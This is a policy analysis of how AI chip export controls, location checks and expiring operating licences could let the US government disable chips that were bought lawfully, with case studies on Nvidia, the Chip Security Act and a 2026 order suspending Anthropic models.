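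The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Company attestations and timed signals would also count. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, and one is enough, so it could implement the act without requiring any electronic location check. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

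The committee's version sets a one-year deadline and applies the duty only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. A lock that needs newly designed hardware would not be feasible on that date, so Commerce could hardly demand one under this clause. The duty also arises only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. Chips already running in a foreign data centre would not be covered until they moved or their user or use changed.

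The text introduced in 2025 came closer to disablement. It told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study whether chips should carry further mechanisms, including ways of modifying how a chip works if someone has acquired it illicitly. That wording would cover slowing down a smuggled chip, but not one whose buyer acquired it lawfully and later came under sanctions. The text also allowed the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user.

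In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still a bill. Its supporters hope to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate version, as Newsroom America reported, and negotiations were continuing on 18 November. Tim Scott's signal of support on 3 December improved its chances. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill during December, which will determine which mechanisms count and whether the study stays in.

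### What the records would give a government imposing sanctions

A location check would not detect that the operator had come under sanctions or that its country had changed alliances, because the chips would not have moved. It also would not show who was using them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or a group with ties to China.

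The records behind the checks are more useful for sanctions than the checks themselves. CSET recommends that a single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands. A verifier can establish that a chip is in Malaysia, but needs such a register to tell whether it belongs there. The issuing state could also use the register to look up how many chips a country holds, which companies own them and how many of them a given set of sanctions would reach.

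For an operator with an export licence, BIS already has the buyer's name, the address and the number of chips from the application. A register would add serial numbers and regular confirmation that the chips are still there. It would add more for chips exported without a licence, because no application exists for them. Before November 2026, these included many of the chips in Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS has now brought under the licence requirement.

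A register would also help after sanctions took effect. Suppose the operator sold 5,000 chips to a neighbour. If those chips then responded from another building, or reported under another company's account, BIS would have evidence of a transfer. If the sale needed an export licence and had none, it would be a violation. General Prohibition Ten would then apply to the chips, even though they were lawfully bought and it had not covered them before.

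Location verification works only while the chips keep reporting, and sanctions give the owner a strong reason to stop them. IAPS describes it as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, not as surveillance they cannot refuse. The operator could uninstall the agent and block messages from the landmark servers in an afternoon. Nvidia is an American company, so a blocking order would probably also force it to stop providing Fleet Intelligence to the operator unless the Treasury made an exception. The government would lose live location data when it most wanted it, although a register a few weeks old would still be a good guide to where 20,000 installed chips were.

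### What would turn a check into a switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that location verification is not a kill switch. Transformer says that delay-based checks don't need one and that the act doesn't require one. They are right about the mechanism. The landmark server measures a delay, the Fleet Intelligence agent reads data and sends it out, and an inspector counts machines. A sanctioned owner could fail or refuse all these checks and its chips would still run at full speed.

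A lock would also need a component in the chip that withholds full performance unless it receives a valid signed message and that is hard for the owner to remove. Someone would have to hold the key, and someone would have to decide what happens when a check fails. In one version, which IAPS calls "region locking," a chip whose location cannot be verified stops working or loses some capability, such as the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, until the owner resolves the problem. IAPS leaves the design of such a lock to other work but lists region locking among the actions regulators could take on the results of a check.

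Region locking would work against smuggling, but it could also disable chips that have not moved, because whoever controls the list of permitted places can change it. If the issuing state removed Malaysia from the list, the operator's chips would fail their next check and stop working because the timing signal would correctly place them near Kuala Lumpur. Sanctions on a single company would need a more specific list, since removing the whole country would also stop other operators' chips there. A register of serial numbers and owners would provide one.

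The supporters' claim therefore holds for what Nvidia has described and what the House committee passed, but it is a weaker guarantee about later versions. In a working verification system, each chip would already have an identity that its owner cannot easily fake, respond routinely to a remote server, and be listed in a register. Remote disablement would need all three. The hardest remaining part is the lock on the chip itself, which neither a location check nor a register provides.

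## Expiring operating licences and remote disablement

Unlike a location check, an operating licence lets whoever holds the licensing key stop a chip anywhere by not renewing its licence. Researchers have published detailed designs for such licences on AI chips since 2024, but the designs have only been simulated. Some commercial software for Nvidia chips already uses similar licensing.

### How a chip checks its licence

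Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that needs new firmware but no new hardware. It works like this:

1. Each chip has a device ID that is very hard to change. The owner sends the ID to a regulator and asks for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file that names the chip, gives the licence a number and states how much the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
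3. When the chip starts up, it confirms that its firmware is genuine and looks for an unused licence. The device ID must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must fit the regulator's public key, which the firmware contains.
4. The chip records the licence number, so that the same licence cannot work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
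5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, a processor's regular ticks, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A modern GPU runs at roughly two billion cycles a second, so this licence would last about 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. A 30-day licence would need about 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

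Two practical limits affect how long a licence should last. In this design a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power, so every restart uses up a licence early. The chip also needs secure memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. A chip with room for 60 entries would need each licence to last about a month to cover five years, even if it never restarted. Daily licences would take more than 1,800 entries. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to produce a new random request at each start-up for the regulator to sign. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but it needs an answer from the regulator every time it restarts.

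### Stopping, slowing and unlinking

Petrie's chip stops when its licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed GPU instead falls to 1% of its normal performance. The 20,000 chips in the running example would then do the work of 200. The operator could perhaps retrieve its data and test its machines, but it could not serve its customers.

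A slowdown can also be partial. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that an expired licence might restrict only one function, such as moving data to and from memory. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated such restrictions on a model of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. Cutting back parts of the memory system reduced performance by up to 80% on calculations typical of language models and needed very little extra circuitry. Ma and Forzani intended the controls to restrain dangerous AI systems, but an expired licence could presumably trigger them too.

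*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a milder fallback, in which an unlicensed chip would keep a basic mode that allowed small groups of chips, or specific approved programs, to go on working. The report compares this to a bill of rights, because it would limit the licence issuer's power over owners. The operator might still be able to run an approved model for existing customers but not train a new one. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the basic mode, so a loophole in it might stay open for the life of the chip.

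The remaining variant limits connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so a chip that can communicate at full speed only within a small approved group is much less useful for training. Ansari describes a proposal that began with a BIS request for comment and would keep traffic outside the group below one gigabyte a second. Such a limit would be a form of revocation if it took effect when a licence lapsed, but not if it were fixed at the factory, since the buyer would then know about it from the start. The limit may be becoming less useful, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds.

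### Withholding a renewal or sending a command

The key holder could instead send the chips a signed command to stop. If it arrives, the command takes effect sooner than withholding a renewal, which does nothing until the current licence runs out. All 20,000 chips could receive the command within minutes.

But the owner controls the chip's network connection, and a chip that never receives the shutdown command keeps running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, likewise argues that there is no dependable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in unknown places. Petrie's design is therefore a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps authorising it to run. Thousands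 of small circuits across the chip each check for permission separately, and each controls a simple operation that the chip needs.

Neither operating licences nor remote disablement needs a permanent connection, but a chip must be online when the key holder sends a disabling command. A licence can be delivered offline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an owner could carry one on a physical drive to a chip with no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for manual as well as automatic renewals. A data centre that keeps its machines offline for security could therefore still use operating licences.

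The two methods also respond differently to a lost connection. A chip that can only be disabled by remote command keeps running, which benefits a sanctioned owner. A chip that needs licence renewals stops when its current licence expires, even if its owner has done nothing wrong. A key holder could combine the methods, using a command to disable a chip quickly and relying on expiry if the command fails, but lawful owners would then bear the risks of both.

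### Timing a refusal

Suppose the US government sanctions the operator, and the key holder stops renewing its licences. If each licence lasts T days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, then after t days

share of chips stopped = t ÷ T

until all of them have stopped. With 30-day licences, about 667 of the 20,000 chips stop each day, half have stopped after 15 days, and all have stopped after 30. The average chip has 15 days left at the time of the refusal. At $440,000 a day for the whole fleet, the operator still gets about $6.6 million worth of use.

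The disruption could come sooner than these averages imply. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, and some jobs need all eight. If chips in the same server renewed on unrelated dates, about 24% of servers would have at least one stopped chip after one day (1 − (29/30)⁸), and about 77% would after five. The operator could avoid this by renewing all the chips in a server together, and would then lose about 83 of its 2,500 servers a day.

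A shorter licence term makes a refusal to renew take effect sooner, but it also makes an ordinary fault more damaging. The table assumes that each chip renews only when its licence expires. The last column shows how many chips would have stopped by the end of a two-day licensing service outage, with no sanctions involved.

| Licence term | Half stopped after | All stopped after | Stopped by a two-day failure |
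|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 20,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 5,714 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1,333 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 444 |

An operator would want to renew early to guard against such failures. Suppose each chip renews its 30-day licence when 10 days remain. A two-day failure would then stop no chips. A refusal would also stop none for the first 10 days, but then 1,000 would stop each day until the last stopped on day 30. A broken connection and a refusal both leave the chip without a new licence, so any reserve that protects the owner against outages also protects it against refusals. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests licence terms of several days, to leave time to restore communications or deliver licences by another route.

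Licences issued in advance further delay the effect of a refusal. If the operator held three unused 30-day licences for every chip, the first chips would stop after 90 days and the last after 120. The extra 90 days of use would be worth about $40 million and would give the operator time to negotiate, go to court or look for other chips. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that regulators require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. In the 2025 design, each licence is issued in response to a new random number from the chip, which greatly limits stockpiling.

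A power cut could undo a staggered schedule, because both of Petrie's designs reset the allowance when a chip loses power. If the operator's site lost power a week after the refusal, every chip without a spare licence would stay off when the power returned, even if its allowance had three weeks left. If the same power cut happened before any sanctions, the licensing service would receive 20,000 requests at once.

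Very short licence terms are mainly attractive when the licence depends on a location check. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a 5G radio and a lock into the chip's package. The chip gets a short "execution lease" each time it passes a timed check through a nearby mobile base station, and it halts if the lease runs out before it passes another. The proposed threshold rejects about one legitimate reply in a thousand, so an operator with 20,000 chips would see about 20 of them wrongly rejected in every round of checks.

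In a replay of simulated timings for 20 honest chips, with 1,000 checks each, a lock that shut a chip down permanently after one failure disabled 11 of them. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one round. A key holder can therefore check chips often without permanently disabling lawful ones, if a stopped chip can recover. The simulation had one chip per base station and no other traffic, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform with thousands of chips in one hall.

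### The key holder's decision

The chip's checks do not reveal why a licence renewal is missing, so a smuggled chip in China and the sanctioned operator's chip in Malaysia halt with the same error. Only the key holder's records distinguish the two owners.

Refusing to renew a licence may even work more reliably against a lawful owner than against someone using smuggled chips. Petrie points out that the user of smuggled chips would have to file false applications to keep them running. A front company like the one in the Super Micro allegations might keep receiving renewals until someone caught it, which is why Petrie suggests random inspections. The sanctioned operator, by contrast, has given its real name, its address and the IDs of its chips, so the key holder would know exactly which 20,000 licences to withhold.

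Designers could limit the grounds for refusing to renew a licence. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to prove their location to function. If renewal were automatic and depended only on location, an operator that came under sanctions would still get renewals as long as its chips stayed somewhere permitted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that whoever runs the landmark servers, which check location, could still shut down a particular chip by not answering it. The report suggests that chips send anonymous requests, so that a server cannot pick out one owner, and that they accept servers run by several different states.

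The signing rules matter just as much. The same report describes systems in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough, and others in which all or a majority must sign. Suppose the United States and Malaysia each hold a key. If either signature is enough, Malaysia can keep the buyer's chips running after the United States refuses to sign. If both are required, either government can stop the chips. "Shared control" could describe both arrangements, but only the either-signature rule protects the buyer from American sanctions. It would also let Malaysia license chips that the United States believed were smuggled, so the United States would find it hard to accept.

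Petrie would not let chipmakers make licensing decisions, because they have a commercial interest in not refusing their customers, but they could distribute the licences. In the firmware design, however, a chipmaker keeps some power even if a regulator issues every licence. The chipmaker signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, so it could release a new version with someone else's key. That key would take effect once the owner installed the update. Petrie's 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit, so no update can change it.

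Both arrangements depend on keeping the private keys safe. Anyone who stole them could license any chip. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out, including those whose owners no government wanted to punish. Petrie suggests precautions such as keeping backups in several places, requiring signatures from several independent parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

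### What exists in late 2026

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 proposed ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates operating licences built on the security features already in commercial chips as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. It places built-in off-switches, remote disablement, and licensing that could resist a hostile state one step lower, at "requires R&D", the rating for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari calls remote disablement politically speculative because many states would not accept it. Built-in limits on linking chips are speculative on technical grounds as well.

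Work published since then has added designs but no product. In July, Ma and Forzani described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. Their own controls exist only in a simulator, as does the November design by Rajaraman and colleagues.

Petrie was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a chipmaker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features, so the firmware could have reached both new chips and those already sold within a year. Nothing in the later papers contradicts this technical assessment. Chipmakers have had little commercial reason to try it, and no law has required them to. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021, and Petrie expects licensing to be simpler because the firmware would not have to detect what the chip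 was being used for.

Hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering on the chip, and another four years for it to become widespread. If a chipmaker started now, the feature would be ready between mid-2028 and late 2030. It would become common between 2032 and 2034, after the operator had retired the chips it is buying today.

A firmware update could still add an operating licence to chips sold without one. Owners would have to install it, and Petrie suggests ways to encourage this, such as making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga prefers incentives aimed at the chipmaker. Under this proposal, firms in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia could buy up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without an export licence if the chips had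 approved security features, but only 200 if they did not. Approved features could include location checks and the ability to slow a chip by revoking its operating licence. The proposal amends an exemption in the since-rescinded diffusion rule, and Burga acknowledges that many of the features still need substantial research.

The firmware version is also weakest where a government might most want to use it, against operators in a country under sanctions. Petrie says it would be open to physical attack, though probably not cheaply or reliably across thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who must avoid discovery from those who don't care about it. A smuggler usually belongs to the first group, and an operator still hoping for more American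 chips probably does too. If the operator's whole country came under sanctions, it would have no more supply to lose and could tamper with the chips openly, perhaps with its government's help. Petrie designed the 2025 version to resist much stronger attackers. Even 10,000 of its security circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, but they would have to be built into the chip during manufacture.

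#### Licences in products on sale

Some companies already sell chips or software with features that depend on a digital licence. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain chip functions once the customer buys a licence.

Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several users share a chip, is a closer equivalent. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability and requests a licence over the network. If it hasn't obtained one after 20 minutes, the software slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its GPUs. After 24 hours without a licence, CUDA stops working. The restrictions end once the machine acquires a licence, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

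The chip proposals describe the same sequence, in which a chip without a licence slows down, then stops, and recovers when the licence is renewed. But here the lock is in the software rather than the chip, and the guide covers virtual desktops, office applications and professional graphics. The lock is therefore not a way to switch off the operator's 20,000 chips, which do a different kind of work. For some other uses, Nvidia relies on the user agreement alone, so a customer without a licence breaks a contract but its chip runs normally.

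The most mature form of remote disablement is a cloud company suspending a customer's access, which Ansari rates as currently deployable and widely used. It needs no special hardware and could cut off a company renting chips from an American provider in an afternoon, but it does not work on chips an operator has bought. *The Closing Window* recommends steering small buyers towards the cloud because renting keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that governments can track.

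#### Drivers, updates and support

Chipmakers also supply things that owners need over the life of a chip, including drivers (the programs through which an operating system uses the chip), security fixes, paid software and technical help. Withdrawing these would hurt the operator, but slowly. An installed driver doesn't normally stop working when its maker stops issuing new ones. The operator would go without fixes for newly discovered flaws, and after some months or years new AI software might require a driver that the operator couldn't get. If paid software had an expiry date, losing it would have a quicker effect, but only on the work that depended on it.

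These levers would become much stronger if chips could not run outdated software. CNAS (2024) proposed a security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips that would stop a chip from working unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and its operating licence, if it had one, was current. Routine updates would then act as licence renewals, so a chipmaker that had to stop serving a sanctioned customer could end up disabling the customer's chips by no longer sending updates, even if the chips had no separate operating licence.

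## Would a government extend these powers from smuggled chips to sold ones?

The US government would probably use working chip controls against a lawful buyer that came under sanctions. If an American company signed the chips' operating licences, the sanctions would probably bar it from renewing them, and the chips would stop working even if no official had decided to switch them off. The government is less likely to revoke a whole country's chips just because that country had moved closer to China, since it would have to decide to do so openly and would hurt American firms too. Both uses depend on a feature that no AI chip on sale is known to have.

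### From a political event to a stopped chip

The table follows the chain for the operator in Malaysia or Indonesia, assuming its 20,000 chips run on 30-day operating licences that Nvidia signs. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Link | Who decides | How fast | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Smugglers, new owners or a foreign government | Days to years before Washington reacts | Nobody notices, or officials disagree about what it means |
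| Legal order | The Treasury, BIS or the President | Hours to months | Diplomats or American firms object, or a court suspends the order |
| Company's compliance | Nvidia's lawyers and executives | About a day | Nvidia sues, or the government grants an exemption |
| Key holder's refusal | Nvidia's licensing staff | Minutes | Another key holder signs instead |
| Effect | Nobody, because the allowance simply runs out | Up to 30 days | The owner has spare licences or tampers with the chips |

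Finding smuggled chips is the slow part. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and about two years later the criminal case is still open and no one has established that the company smuggled anything. Once investigators had the device IDs of smuggled chips, the rest could take a month. General Prohibition Ten already bars Nvidia from knowingly servicing such chips, so Nvidia would not need a new order to stop renewing. To challenge the refusal in court, a smuggler would have to admit to having the chips.

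A lawful buyer that later comes under sanctions is much easier to find than a buyer of smuggled chips, and the legal order to stop serving it can take effect without any official having considered its chips. Suppose a Chinese company whose property the Treasury has blocked buys half of the operator. Treasury rules then treat the operator as blocked too, although no official has named it. Nvidia might take weeks to learn of the share sale, but would then have to stop serving the operator at once. The operator could ask its new shareholder to sell, or ask the Treasury for relief. Requests for relief often take many months, but the operator's last operating licence would expire within 30 days.

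If the President imposed comprehensive sanctions on Malaysia, every local operator would be in the same position as the sanctioned operator. That is hard to imagine for a country that trades so heavily with the United States. It is easier to imagine Malaysia aligning with China without being sanctioned, but no existing rule would then stop Nvidia from renewing. If a new Malaysian government signed a defence pact with Beijing, Washington would have to write an order that covered renewals, or move Malaysia into the arms-embargo group and declare that each renewal counted as an export. Officials would argue about it for weeks or months. They would also have to exempt American cloud companies with data centres in Malaysia, and those companies would be lobbying against the order. Any of these steps could fail, whereas the sanctioned operator's chips stop working unless someone intervenes.

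### When sanctions forbid renewal

A blocking order forbids American companies to provide services to the target. Signing a new operating licence every month looks like a service, since the chipmaker does it for the owner's benefit and the owner can't run its chips without it. If it is, Nvidia would have to let a blocked owner's licence lapse, and the chips would stop working because of a sanctions decision that had nothing to do with them.

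No court has settled whether renewal is a service. The operator could argue that it paid for five years of use at the start and that each renewal only confirms what it already owns. A judge might accept that, but Nvidia's lawyers would have to decide first, and renewing wrongly would be much riskier than refusing wrongly. If Nvidia renewed and the Treasury objected, the company could face heavy penalties and its executives could be prosecuted. If it refused when renewal was legal, it would face a contract claim, and most commercial contracts of this kind excuse a supplier that stops because of sanctions.

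Microsoft was similarly cautious in July 2025, when it suspended email and other services that Nayara Energy had paid for. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case suggests that a company may cut off a customer before anyone orders it to, and that a customer with a good legal argument can sometimes get service restored quickly. Nayara's argument would not help an operator that the US Treasury had blocked.

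The ban's effect on sold chips depends on who holds the key that signs their operating licences. If a US agency held it, the ban would probably not bind the agency, because Treasury sanctions rules generally exempt the government's own official business. Someone in the agency would have to decide to refuse a licence, and could be asked to justify that decision. Leaving the key with the chipmaker looks less political, but it makes revocation more automatic, because the company would have to obey the ban. If a Malaysian agency could sign alone, the chips would keep running, although Washington could threaten to sanction that agency.

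The type of restriction also matters, because the Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but not services in general. A listed operator would lose its renewals only if each one counted as a controlled software key. BIS could then require an export licence for every renewal and refuse to grant one.

#### Exemptions and wind-down periods

The Treasury often softens sanctions by issuing a general licence, a public permission for otherwise forbidden dealings, to give companies time to wind down their contracts. If it gave Nvidia 30 days and let it renew as usual during that time, each of the operator's chips would get one more 30-day licence. The first chips would stop on day 30, half would have stopped by day 45, and the last would stop on day 60. The operator would gain 30 days of use for the whole fleet, worth about $13 million, unless the Treasury barred renewals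 from outlasting the wind-down period.

A longer reprieve is possible. After BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a temporary licence that let American firms keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones. It kept extending the licence until August 2020, partly because rural American phone companies relied on Huawei equipment. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule on remote access also has a conditional 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way, besides the 90 days for data centres that already serve Chinese customers.

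Exemptions would therefore probably delay many revocations, and might prevent some. But whereas officials usually have to act to cut a company off, here one would have to sign a document to keep a sanctioned company's AI chips running, possibly during the crisis that had led to the sanctions. Washington had a reason to grant Huawei exemptions because Americans used Huawei's products. An operator whose customers included hospitals, banks or American firms could make a similar case, but one that mostly served its own government would find that much harder.

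### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

#### The order to Anthropic

The US government has already used export controls to make a company withdraw a product that customers were using. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it an escalation in the use of export controls.

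The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. It thought the finding was too minor to justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and objected that the government had not followed a transparent process grounded in technical facts. But it announced the same day that it was complying.

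Anthropic also cut off more people than the order named. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff, so Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A chipmaker might likewise withhold renewals from every operator it thought might have a sanctioned owner until its lawyers had checked.

Anthropic seems to have complied because the order was legally binding. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. A company that turns down a White House request may still obey a binding directive within hours, even one it considers wrong.

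The government reversed the order quickly, in stages. In late June it let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that exporting the models no longer required a licence (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored global access on 1 July. It also promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release, and to assign research teams to the government's security priorities. Bove describes the result as a fragile truce, with a risk that the government could still have the models turned off again.

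Foreign customers had little part in this. Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department, and a group of American organisations got Mythos back first. An operator in Malaysia would probably also have to wait while Nvidia and the US government settled the matter, and Nvidia would be protecting its own interests.

The precedent is strong evidence about speed and compliance but weaker evidence about motive. Officials were worried about a flaw in the product, and nothing suggests that they meant to punish foreign users or their governments. Anthropic also ran the models as an online service, so it could stop them by closing access. Nvidia has no such control over a chip in someone else's building, though an operating licence that expires would give it something close.

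#### The H20 and H200

The US government has changed its chip policy even more often. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with the limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed an export licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of the more powerful H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

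By December the pressure had shifted toward tighter export controls. Faisal reports that on 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

These decisions show that an official assurance about chips may last only months. But each concerned future sales, so they don't show that Washington wants to disable chips already in use. The H20s already in China kept working throughout the 2025 stoppage, but this is poor evidence of restraint because nobody had a way to disable them.

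The two episodes also suggest how long a reversible revocation might last. The order to Anthropic stood for 18 days. With 30-day operating licences and evenly spread renewal dates, a refusal of that length would have stopped 12,000 of the operator's 20,000 chips, or 8,000 if the operator always renewed with 10 days in reserve. The H20 stoppage lasted about three months. A refusal that long would have stopped all 20,000 chips within 30 days and kept most of them off for about two more months. The chips would work again once renewals resumed, but the operator might permanently lose customers.

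### Pressure to use the feature

Building secure operating licences into AI chips would take years and a lot of money. After that, refusing one more buyer would only require adding some device IDs to a list. Today, officials can act against a sanctioned operator by cutting off its future supply, which might take a year or two to hurt it. If they could also stop its existing chips within a month, some officials would surely propose doing so. The greater harm would come later, as other buyers lost confidence, and much of it would fall on chipmakers and future administrations.

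A crisis would make that suggestion harder to resist. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia. Less than three weeks after BIS announced the rule, Scott told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut" and the key thrown away, Mollman reports. Companies feel the pressure too. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes reports that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. That was more than a week before BIS announced its rule, so Nvidia seems to have acted on what it expected Washington to want.

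According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has widened its controls on advanced chips "in fits and starts" since October 2022, despite the reversals. The controls first covered shipments to China, then Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and now the renting of computing power over the internet. Each extension closed a gap in the previous rules. Chips that a sanctioned company already owns are another gap, which may have stayed open mainly because BIS has no good way to close it.

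Some advocates of chip controls would let regulators change the rules after chips are sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes hardware that could shut down large clusters of chips if they exceeded a set limit on computing power, to pause dangerous AI development. Regulators could lower the limit quickly, because AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. An owner whose cluster met the limit one year could exceed it the next without changing anything. The proposal is for a global safety regime and does not involve sanctions, but a chip that can enforce a changing safety limit can also enforce a changing sanctions policy, and a buyer would have trouble accepting one use without the other.

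Kellerman goes further in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, arguing that such tools would probably make coercion easier even if they were designed to prevent catastrophes. He thinks the government could plausibly order companies to disable chips during a war. He draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of "weaponised interdependence", which holds that states controlling the central points of an economic network can use them against rivals. In 2020, for instance, the United States cut Huawei off from many foreign-made chips by threatening their makers' access to American software and equipment. Kellerman also notes that European governments worry about the American F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on software updates and maintenance that the United States could withhold.

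This argument is most convincing in wartime. If a country hosting 20,000 American chips joined the other side, a government that could switch them off would have little reason to leave them running. Kellerman's reasoning is weaker for ordinary disputes, where the theory explains why Washington could use its position but not why it would use it up in a quarrel with Malaysia. He also accepts that the power would fade if China developed chips that buyers could use instead.

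### Reasons for restraint

American policy is to sell AI technology widely. BIS said in the press release for its November rule that the United States was committed to promoting global adoption of American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete packages of American AI hardware and software to allies and partners. Disabling lawfully bought chips would undercut that policy, and the Commerce Department, which both promotes and controls exports, would have to defend the contradiction. But BIS also promised in the press release to protect sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security, and officials would probably describe a sanctioned buyer's use of the chips that way.

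A threat to revoke may also be most useful before anyone carries it out. An operator that fears losing its chips has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. After the first revocation, every other buyer would know the risk was real, and some would start looking for other suppliers. A careful government would therefore save the power for something important rather than use it over a minor dispute. But in a major war, it might value an immediate effect more than future sales.

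The argument from self-interest also assumes that somebody weighs the drawbacks of revocation beforehand. If sanctions make renewal illegal, the first person to think about the operator's chips may be a lawyer at Nvidia, who has no authority to weigh American foreign policy. Treasury officials might learn of the problem only when the operator or its government complains. Self-interest is therefore a better reason to expect Washington to reverse an accidental revocation than to expect it to avoid one.

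Retaliation is a more dependable restraint, at least when the target's government has some means of retaliating. After BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed firms in September 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earth exports the following month, and by November the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China could respond in the same way if the United States disabled chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully, such as licensed H200s. It has also prepared its public argument. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, told its audience the Chip Security Act included a remote kill switch, although the bill did not itself require one and left any further mechanisms to a later assessment by Commerce.

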